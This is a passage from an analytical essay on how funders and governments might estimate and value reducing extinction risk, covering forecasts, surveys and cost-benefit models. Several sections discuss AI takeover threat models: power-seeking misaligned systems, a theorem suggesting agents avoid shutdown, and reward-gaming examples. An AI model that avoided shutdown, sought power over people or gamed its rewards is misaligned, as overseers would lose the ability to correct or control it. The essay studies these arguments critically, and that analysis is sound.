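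The sharpest criticism concerns the idea that an AI might spare humans because it cares about them slightly. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a slight share of your resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of everything an AI could ever reach might be a whole galaxy, and the AI might have better uses for a galaxy than saving the Earth. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a galaxy to save the Earth, and that people are like this too, since even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

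MacAskill and Greenblatt are right that keeping humans alive would take an AI few resources. Whether an AI that had just taken over would use even those few resources this way depends on its motives, and there is no such AI to study. MacAskill's figure also runs only to 2100, while Greenblatt counts any extinction within 300 years of the takeover. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes a slower process, in which people voluntarily hand over more and more power, and concludes that humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. Humans could therefore still be alive in 2100, as MacAskill expects, but extinct by 2300.

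If the invented 1% were the chance of an AI takeover, Greenblatt's figures would make the extinction risk 0.25%. The grant would save about 4,000 expected lives at $2,500 each, since a takeover would kill half of humanity on average. The dispute over the second factor therefore changes the extinction risk by perhaps a factor of four for AI and by a factor of thousands for nuclear war.

### Frequencies and causal models

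The best evidence for a probability is a long record of similar events. Asteroid surveys provide something close to this, but the history of nuclear war does not. Nuclear weapons were used in war in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, a rate of about 1.3% a year, but that rate rests on a single case from a time when only one country had the bomb.

Advanced AI has no track record, so researchers have to look for a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to supply a frequency. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected several and remarked that nobody seemed to have tried this before, largely because superhuman AI has no precedent. The choice of class can determine the estimate. Treating humans as a typical mammal species gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century, while treating them as a species that has just met a more capable rival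 gives a much higher chance. Researchers can't tell from the fossil record which comparison is better.

The alternative is a causal model, which breaks the event into steps and gives each a probability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known one for AI, with six premises about what will happen by 2070:

| Premise | Probability, if the premises above hold |
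|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and act will be possible and affordable | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems with the intended goals will be much harder than building attractive ones with the wrong goals | 40% |
| Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
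| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The model makes it easier to see where people disagree, but its inputs are still subjective, and a product of six guesses can look more rigorous than one guess without being more accurate. The 5% is also an estimate of existential risk, not extinction risk. Applying Greenblatt's one-in-four estimate gives an extinction risk of a little over 1%.

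### Whether AI would seek that much power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the reasoning behind the third and fourth premises. Both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad points out that this covers three claims of increasing strength:

- Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
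- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Thorstad says that Carlsmith's argument needs the strongest claim, but most defences support only the weaker ones. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught. People have several goals at once, and most care about fairness and other people.

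The informal defence of the strong claim begins with how training can go wrong. Designers may reward something slightly different from what they want. In one experiment, a system that was supposed to water tomatoes was rewarded for how few looked dry, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts this but notes that the systems were very simple and that the errors were nowhere near large enough to make the disempowerment of humanity acceptable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

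There is also a formal defence, a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Their agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most value the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The theorem compares two states, one of which offers all the options of the other and more once the states are relabelled. Of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, at least as many give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the other. An agent that is switched off can reach no other state, so under most arrangements it does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also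 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad raises three objections:

- **Avoiding shutdown is not taking over the world.** The theorem helps to explain why an AI already bent on disempowering humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to do so.
- **The result is easy to turn round.** Replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same theorem, most arrangements of rewards now favour going in and staying there. Either this is a cheap solution to the problem, or counting options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do.
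- **Training does not hand out rewards at random.** Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her isn't lucky to have escaped all the arrangements of values that favour robbery. Upbringing made some values far likelier than others, and training may do the same.

These are good objections to the theorem as evidence for takeover. The best reply for Carlsmith is that the argument requires less than Thorstad says. The strong claim covers a wide range of agents, while the fourth premise requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power. If thousands of developers and users run millions of AI agents, a rare failure may be enough. GPT-4o's refusal is also weak evidence, because it suggests that the model knows what people consider wrong but doesn't show how a far more capable system would act when left to pursue a long task on its own.

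AI Impacts, a research group, gives a different reply. It argues that people find it harder to get resources and influence when there are agents more capable than they are with different goals. Humanity could therefore lose out without any AI setting out to control the world. But people would have to keep losing ground without stopping the process, and the AIs would still need to have the wrong goals, so Thorstad's demand for evidence about those goals applies here too.

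Thorstad has shown that a leading argument does not establish its conclusion, which is a reason to lower the probability but not to set it near zero. Halving the probability of each of the two disputed premises would reduce Carlsmith's 5% to about 1.3%, or about 0.3% for extinction if one takeover in four kills everyone.

### The 2022 tournament and how it has aged

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other hazards. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and finally in mixed groups where each side could try to persuade the other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study of scientific research, treats the results as the gold standard for estimating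 the risk of biological catastrophes, though it stresses how much the two groups disagreed.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years (extinction included) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Dividing the median probability of extinction by the median probability of catastrophe suggests that experts expected about 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about 11%. These figures are rough, because the ratio of two medians may not match any one person's opinion. The "one in ten" in the invented request is close to the superforecasters' figure.

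The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, and few people changed their minds even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. These hazards have little in common, so the estimates may reflect a general outlook as much as knowledge of each hazard. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute did not claim that the experts were typical of their fields.

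By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among the experts and $4.50 among the superforecasters.

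Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group beat simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. People's accuracy also had no meaningful correlation with how much long-term risk they expected. A funder therefore cannot settle the argument by siding with whoever has been more accurate so far.

The superforecasters' 0.38% is also out of date as a guide to superforecasters' views on AI. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.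 The survey did not ask about extinction, so nobody knows whether the earlier gap between the groups on that question has closed.

### What recent surveys asked

An applicant looking for a high number can choose from several newer surveys. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed its attendees. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of AI researchers in autumn 2023.

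| Survey | How people were chosen | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 59 people | Organisers invited them as leaders in work on existential risk, and they agreed to share their answers | Chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 people | Invitations, colleagues' nominations and a public sign-up form, with a minimum of relevant work | Chance that each of 24 AI risks causes catastrophic harm by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24, if nobody takes new precautions |
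| Grace and colleagues, 2,778 people | They had published in leading AI venues | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |

None of these results is a probability of extinction. At the summit, one respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Others disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and one did not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans in their current form no longer existed. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most people who work on existential risk have already decided that it is serious, which probably pushes their estimates above those of AI researchers in general.

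The Delphi study is even easier to misread. In it, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold without threatening human survival. The highest probability, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths had produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same year. They also caution that the experts rated only risks within their own fields, which may be the ones that worry them most.

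Even careful writers can easily leave out a number's context. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, there is no good reference class or tested theory from which to calculate such a probability, and forecasters have no track record with events of this kind. They concluded that the estimates are subjective opinions and that expressing them as percentages gives them false authority.

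The tournament supports much of this. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%. In a related survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people gave them as odds ("1 in so many") than when they gave percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would have affected experts and superforecasters less, since they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities, but nobody can say how much less without testing those groups.

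The usual answer is that a funder who has to say yes or no is acting on some probability anyway. Suppose the funder will pay at most $5,500 per life, the top of GiveWell's range. For $10 million the invented request must then save at least 1,818 expected lives. If one catastrophe in ten kills everyone and the applicant is right about the effect of the money, the lowest probability of catastrophe that justifies the grant is

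1,818 ÷ (1/10,000 × 1,520,000,000) ≈ 1.2%

A funder who pays is acting as if the probability is at least 1.2%, and one who refuses because of the cost is acting as if it is lower. Funders who decline to name a number still make this choice, but their decision is harder to check because nobody can see what they would have to believe for it to be right.

Working backwards like this also asks less of the evidence, since the funder only has to decide which side of 1.2% the truth is likely to be on. If every serious estimate is below that, their unreliability hardly matters. If they run from 0.3% to 5%, the disagreement could change the decision, and it may be worth paying for more research before paying for the project. (When the threshold itself is tiny, there is a further question about whether to multiply by such probabilities at all.)

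The answer works better for a foundation, which can gamble its own money on its own best guess, than for a government. A government that bans a line of research burdens people who may not share its guess, and it owes them reasons they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. A funder can apply the same test to a grant by asking whether it would still be worthwhile at a tenth of the stated risk. The invented request would fail this test, because at 0.1% each expected life would cost about $66,000.

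## Estimating the value of prevention for people alive today

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, through measures such as road safety rules and pollution limits. Economists have applied the same methods to extinction. Their analyses can leave out future generations entirely, so that the benefit of preventing extinction is the survival of people alive now.

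If only the lives of people alive today count, extinction has no special status. A catastrophe that kills 99% of people is 99% as bad as one that kills everyone, so a funding applicant gains little by showing that a hazard could kill the last survivors. The case for funding depends on the chance of mass death and the cost of lowering it.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is calculated from what people or governments pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which implies a value of $10 million. Economists estimate this value by asking people directly or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2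 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012.

The figure is the most that is worth paying to save a life, not an estimate of what saving one costs. It also comes from choices about very small risks and may not hold for larger ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death might not pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, because few people could give up that much without hardship.

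### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones used this method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk. Jones acknowledges that the comparison has many limitations and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

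If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Because the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, it can be spread over two decades, at roughly 5% of GDP a year. But $100,000 is the value of removing the entire 1% risk, and spending may not achieve that.

Jones's model therefore includes the effect of spending. (It uses the phrase "existential risk", but the event in the model kills everyone, so the quantity is extinction risk.) A typical person divides income between consumption and prevention. Prevention makes it likelier that this person will survive to enjoy the future, and the best division is the one where the last dollar does equal good on either side. If s is the share of income that goes to prevention, this condition becomes

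s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

- **Elasticity** is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks that it is plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would turn a 1% risk into 0.9999%. This is the same ratio as tractability in the importance, tractability, neglectedness method, where the invented applicant's figure was 0.001.
- **Risk** is the chance of extinction that remains to be reduced. Jones takes 1% over the next two decades as a benchmark.
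- **Value of life** is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

Multiplying the three gives a rough answer:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Spending about 1.8% of GDP might therefore be right. A funder can't just put today's elasticity into the formula, because the formula describes the best level of spending, and elasticity changes as spending grows.

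For more exact results Jones replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve of diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, x is spending per person, N is the number of people, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. The baseline case assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that the risk without spending is 1%, and that half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

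| Case | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs. Including the welfare of future people would raise these figures. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the exact number is unknowable but "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

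### Where the best amount is zero

In a third of the simulations the best amount to spend was nothing. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Prevention is not worth starting if

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and the value of the removable risk is measured in years of GDP. The baseline figures are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and optimal spending would be zero. Optimal spending would also be zero if spending were one-fifth as effective. In the model, optimal spending is 7.2% of GDP every year when a year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, but zero when it removes 10%.

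The estimate therefore depends on how effective mitigation would be, which nobody has measured. Jones set effectiveness at 0.5 in the baseline and drew it uniformly from 0 to 0.99 in the simulations. The 8.1% is an average across those simulations. The uniform range makes it very unlikely that spending a year's GDP would achieve almost nothing, which is a strong assumption about a problem that researchers may not know how to solve. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls the basic argument incomplete without considering how effective mitigation is.

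The large percentages also fail a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, a cut of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, so the recommended programme costs about four times what it is worth.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the ten years before the danger arrives as a single period, and all ten years of spending count towards lowering the risk. But it measures the value of life in years of consumption, then compares that value with a decade's consumption as though it were one year's. In the test above, 0.6 of a year's GDP is only 0.06 of a decade's, so the product at baseline is 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction reduces the rough 1.8%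 to about 0.18% a year for ten years, which is still around $56 billion a year for the United States.

An applicant should not quote the 15.8% or the 8.1% as estimates of what society ought to spend. The formula's reasoning is sound, though, and the corrected result is less discouraging than it looks. The first safety projects would need to be only about three times as effective as Jones assumes to be worth their cost, and the first projects in a field are often much more effective than later ones.

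In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on the low risk estimates they attribute to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts the danger. Their calculation compares risky AI with a world in which AI's benefits are certain, so the figure is the value of complete safety, which no one knows how to achieve.

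Counting only living people can also favour taking the risk. Jones describes earlier work on an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Fairly cautious people would accept a risk of 2% or less in exchange for the extra income. If the AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, the same people would accept about 25%, because it makes little difference to someone alive today whether they die from cancer or AI. Anyone who argues for slowing AI down therefore has to count the people whom faster medical progress would have saved.

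### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

Jones asks how much to spend before saying what to buy, whereas Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* starts with a list of projects for the US government, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect the projects to cost less than $400 billion in total over ten years.

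They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than usual. They combine Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

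Shulman and Thornley say that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 expected American lives

181,500 × $7,000,000 ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million value of life is the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used for 2021, and the last line discounts the benefit for ten years at 7% a year, the highest official rate. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. With a mid-range value of life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

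Shulman and Thornley argue carefully for everything except the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they assert. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than they give. On their cautious assumptions, the package's benefits to living Americans fall short of its cost if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

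Assessing the package as a whole also hides differences between its parts. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list, about $300 billion is for biosecurity, and up to $10 billion each is for nuclear war and AI. Yet AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimate. The package would still pass a cost-benefit test if the AI research achieved the entire 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk and the other measures achieved nothing.

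The case for the biosecurity projects has better evidence behind it, because it doesn't depend on extinction or on billions of deaths. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the projects cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this calculation is based on an observed frequency. An applicant in biosecurity may be able to make a persuasive case for funding without mentioning extinction.

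### The limit on what governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a priority, but they argue that governments should not base their budgets on it. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, even a minuscule reduction in existential risk could justify enormous sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for it. Voters would not accept that, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists have moral reasons to respect voters' preferences.

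This limit excludes some projects. A refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild might do a lot to prevent extinction, but would save almost nobody alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend on refuges only what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. At $5 per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

Leaving out future generations also changes the ranking of hazards. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore much more valuable to someone who counts present lives than to someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term potential.

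Shulman and Thornley argue that counting only the benefits to people alive today would do little harm to future generations, because the best projects against existential risk pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Projects also overlap, so one removes less risk once another is in place. In their example, a pathogen has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak and a 10% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and a detection network would halve the second. Either project alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that funders using cost-benefit analysis would find and support the best projects.

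These calculations also rely on cost-benefit analysis being a standard tool of American government, which is less secure than it was. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution. Why governments spend so much less than these calculations would justify is a separate question, which bears on whether the area is neglected.

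### Why published costs per life differ so much

Estimates of the cost of saving a present life by reducing extinction risk range from $125 to more than $100,000. One of the higher figures comes from work by two biosecurity researchers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, costed a century of upgrades that would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. They put it at about $250 billion and assumed that it would lower existential risk from biological weapons by 1% of its existing level. Effective altruists have since combined this with Ord's 3% risk and a population of 8 billion:

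$250 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.03) ≈ $104,000 per life

The lowest figures come from a target some effective altruists have proposed for existential-risk funding in general, which is $100 million to $1 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction. Dividing by the expected number of lives saved gives $125 to $1,250 per life.

Converting each estimate to the price of the same cut in risk shows where the gap comes from:

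| Estimate | What the money is assumed to do | Price of a 0.1-point cut | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | A year of US GDP takes the risk from 1% to 0.75% | about $12 trillion | about $1.5 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, with Ord's risk | $250 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk | about $830 billion | $104,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion removes 0.1 points | $400 billion | $80,000, if 5 billion would die |
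| 80,000 Hours and the invented request | $100 billion removes 1 point | $10 billion | $1,250 |
| Target for existential-risk grants | $100 million to $1 billion removes 0.01 points | $1–10 billion | $125–$1,250 |

Every figure in the last column except Shulman and Thornley's is based on the same 8 billion lives, so the differences come almost entirely from assumptions about how much a dollar will reduce the risk. Bed nets fall between the two groups, at the roughly $4,500 per life that effective altruists have used in these comparisons. To match them, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk that saved 8 million expected lives would have to cost no more than $36 billion.

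None of these assumptions is based on an observed fall in extinction risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie do start from a real programme, which the World Bank estimated would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They assumed it would reduce extinction risk by only 1%, because an attacker would probably design a weapon to defeat medical defences. The $104,000 figure is too high in one respect, because it includes the programme's whole $250 billion cost but leaves out the benefit of preventing ordinary pandemics.

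The target price does not come from any particular project. The person who proposed it called the numbers off-the-cuff and later leaned towards thinking the true cost was higher. The figures were also partly based on refuges, which would not save most people, so dividing by 8 billion overstates how many people alive today would be saved.

Some effective altruists regard the $104,000 biosecurity figure as conservative, divide it by 100, and use about $1,000 as their best guess. Biosecurity's cost per life saved then falls from 23 times that of bed nets to less than a quarter of it, which reverses their ranking without any new evidence about pandemics. There may be projects a hundred times more cost-effective than upgrading every health system in the world, but applicants should name a specific one.

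When spending removes a fixed fraction of a risk, the size of the risk can determine whether the spending is good value. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also calculated costs with future benefits discounted at 5% a year, which makes the distant future count for almost nothing. Using a survey of conference participants, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were as high as 2%, they found a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life saved. This is below the $100,000 that rich countries usually accept for medical spending. With two more conservative estimates of the risk, the cost was between $190,000 and $16 million, making ordinary healthcare better value.

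### A nation's budget and a donor's grant

Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), used Jones's result to argue that the United States alone should spend thousands of times what the whole world spends on AI safety. A commenter replied that charities in poor countries save lives for about $5,000 each, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation, so the same money would save far more people there, and with much more certainty. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use such values for their own citizens.

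The two tests can give opposite answers about the same project. The hypothetical $10 million grant cuts everyone's risk of death by one in a million, which saves about 8,000 lives worldwide in expectation, including about 330 among 330 million Americans. At $10 million each, the American lives alone are worth $3.3 billion, or 330 times the cost of the grant. If the extinction risk were 330 times lower, at about 0.003%, the grant would break even for Americans, but each life saved worldwide would cost about $410,000, some 90 times as much as with bed nets. At that level of risk, a US official could reasonably approve the grant, but a donor free to give anywhere should refuse it.

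A donor also needs to know what a particular organisation will do with the money, and what would happen without it. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant to date, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to prevent 67,000 deaths at about $4,100 each. The money will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits the grant with only 46 million extra, partly because another funder would have bought some anyway. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its standard benchmark, and the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. Its minimum for funding is 6 times, so the grant has a sizeable chance of falling short.

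An applicant who cites a percentage of GDP has not shown how a donor should spend the next $10 million. Even if the United States ought to spend $56 billion a year on AI safety, the donor still does not know whether to fund interpretability research, a policy institute or more bed nets.

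## Adding the value of future generations

If future generations count, extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Counting those descendants can also lower the cost per expected life saved by a factor of a million, depending on how long humanity would last if it survived this century.

### Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's calculation

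At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Pettigrew (2022) quantifies the comparison in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. If 10 billion people live on it throughout, peace leads to 10¹⁹ years of human life. If the survivors of the 99% war take a thousand years to recover, that war eliminates fewer than 10¹³ of those years. Extinction eliminates nearly all 10¹⁹, about a million times as many.

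Bostrom used the same idea to argue that existential risk should be a global priority. He assumed a population of only 1 billion for a billion years, with each person living for a century, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. He called this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. He then asked what it would be worth to reduce the risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸:

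10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ = 100 million expected lives

The hypothetical $10 million grant would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, a hundred times the reduction in Bostrom's example. By Bostrom's arithmetic, it would save 10 billion expected lives at a tenth of a cent each, compared with $1,250 per life when only living people are counted. Thorstad cites another low estimate, from Greaves and MacAskill, that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved.

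These figures depend on three premises: that future lives count as much as present ones, that the future will be good on balance, and that if humanity survives now, it will survive for a very long time. Much of the dispute about the arithmetic concerns the third premise, which is an empirical claim.

### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, tests the third premise with a model that he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same extinction risk, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of getting through the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

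v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. It adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Survival is worth this century plus everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

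fr × v/r = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. When the risk is high, a proportional cut adds more to the chance of survival, but survival is worth less because another catastrophe is likely to follow soon. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

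When risk is high, the case for the project is even weaker if the project reduces risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

This is awkward for applicants who cite a high risk as the reason to fund them. Thorstad considers several ways they might respond. One is that later centuries will be worth more than this one, because more people will live then and live better. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, the gain becomes fv/r. If it is worth N² times as much, the gain is fv(2 − r)/r². For a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, the results are:

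| Risk per century | Every century worth the same | Value grows in proportion to N | Value grows in proportion to N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises them most for people who think the risk is low. Another response is that the project might lower the risk in all future centuries, for instance by founding an institution that lasts. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. The second figure is large, but far below the ten million centuries in Bostrom's calculation.

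In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad points out that the argument uses expected value and is compatible with the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist. Advocates who accept both cannot dismiss the result as a disagreement about ethics.

### A time of perils

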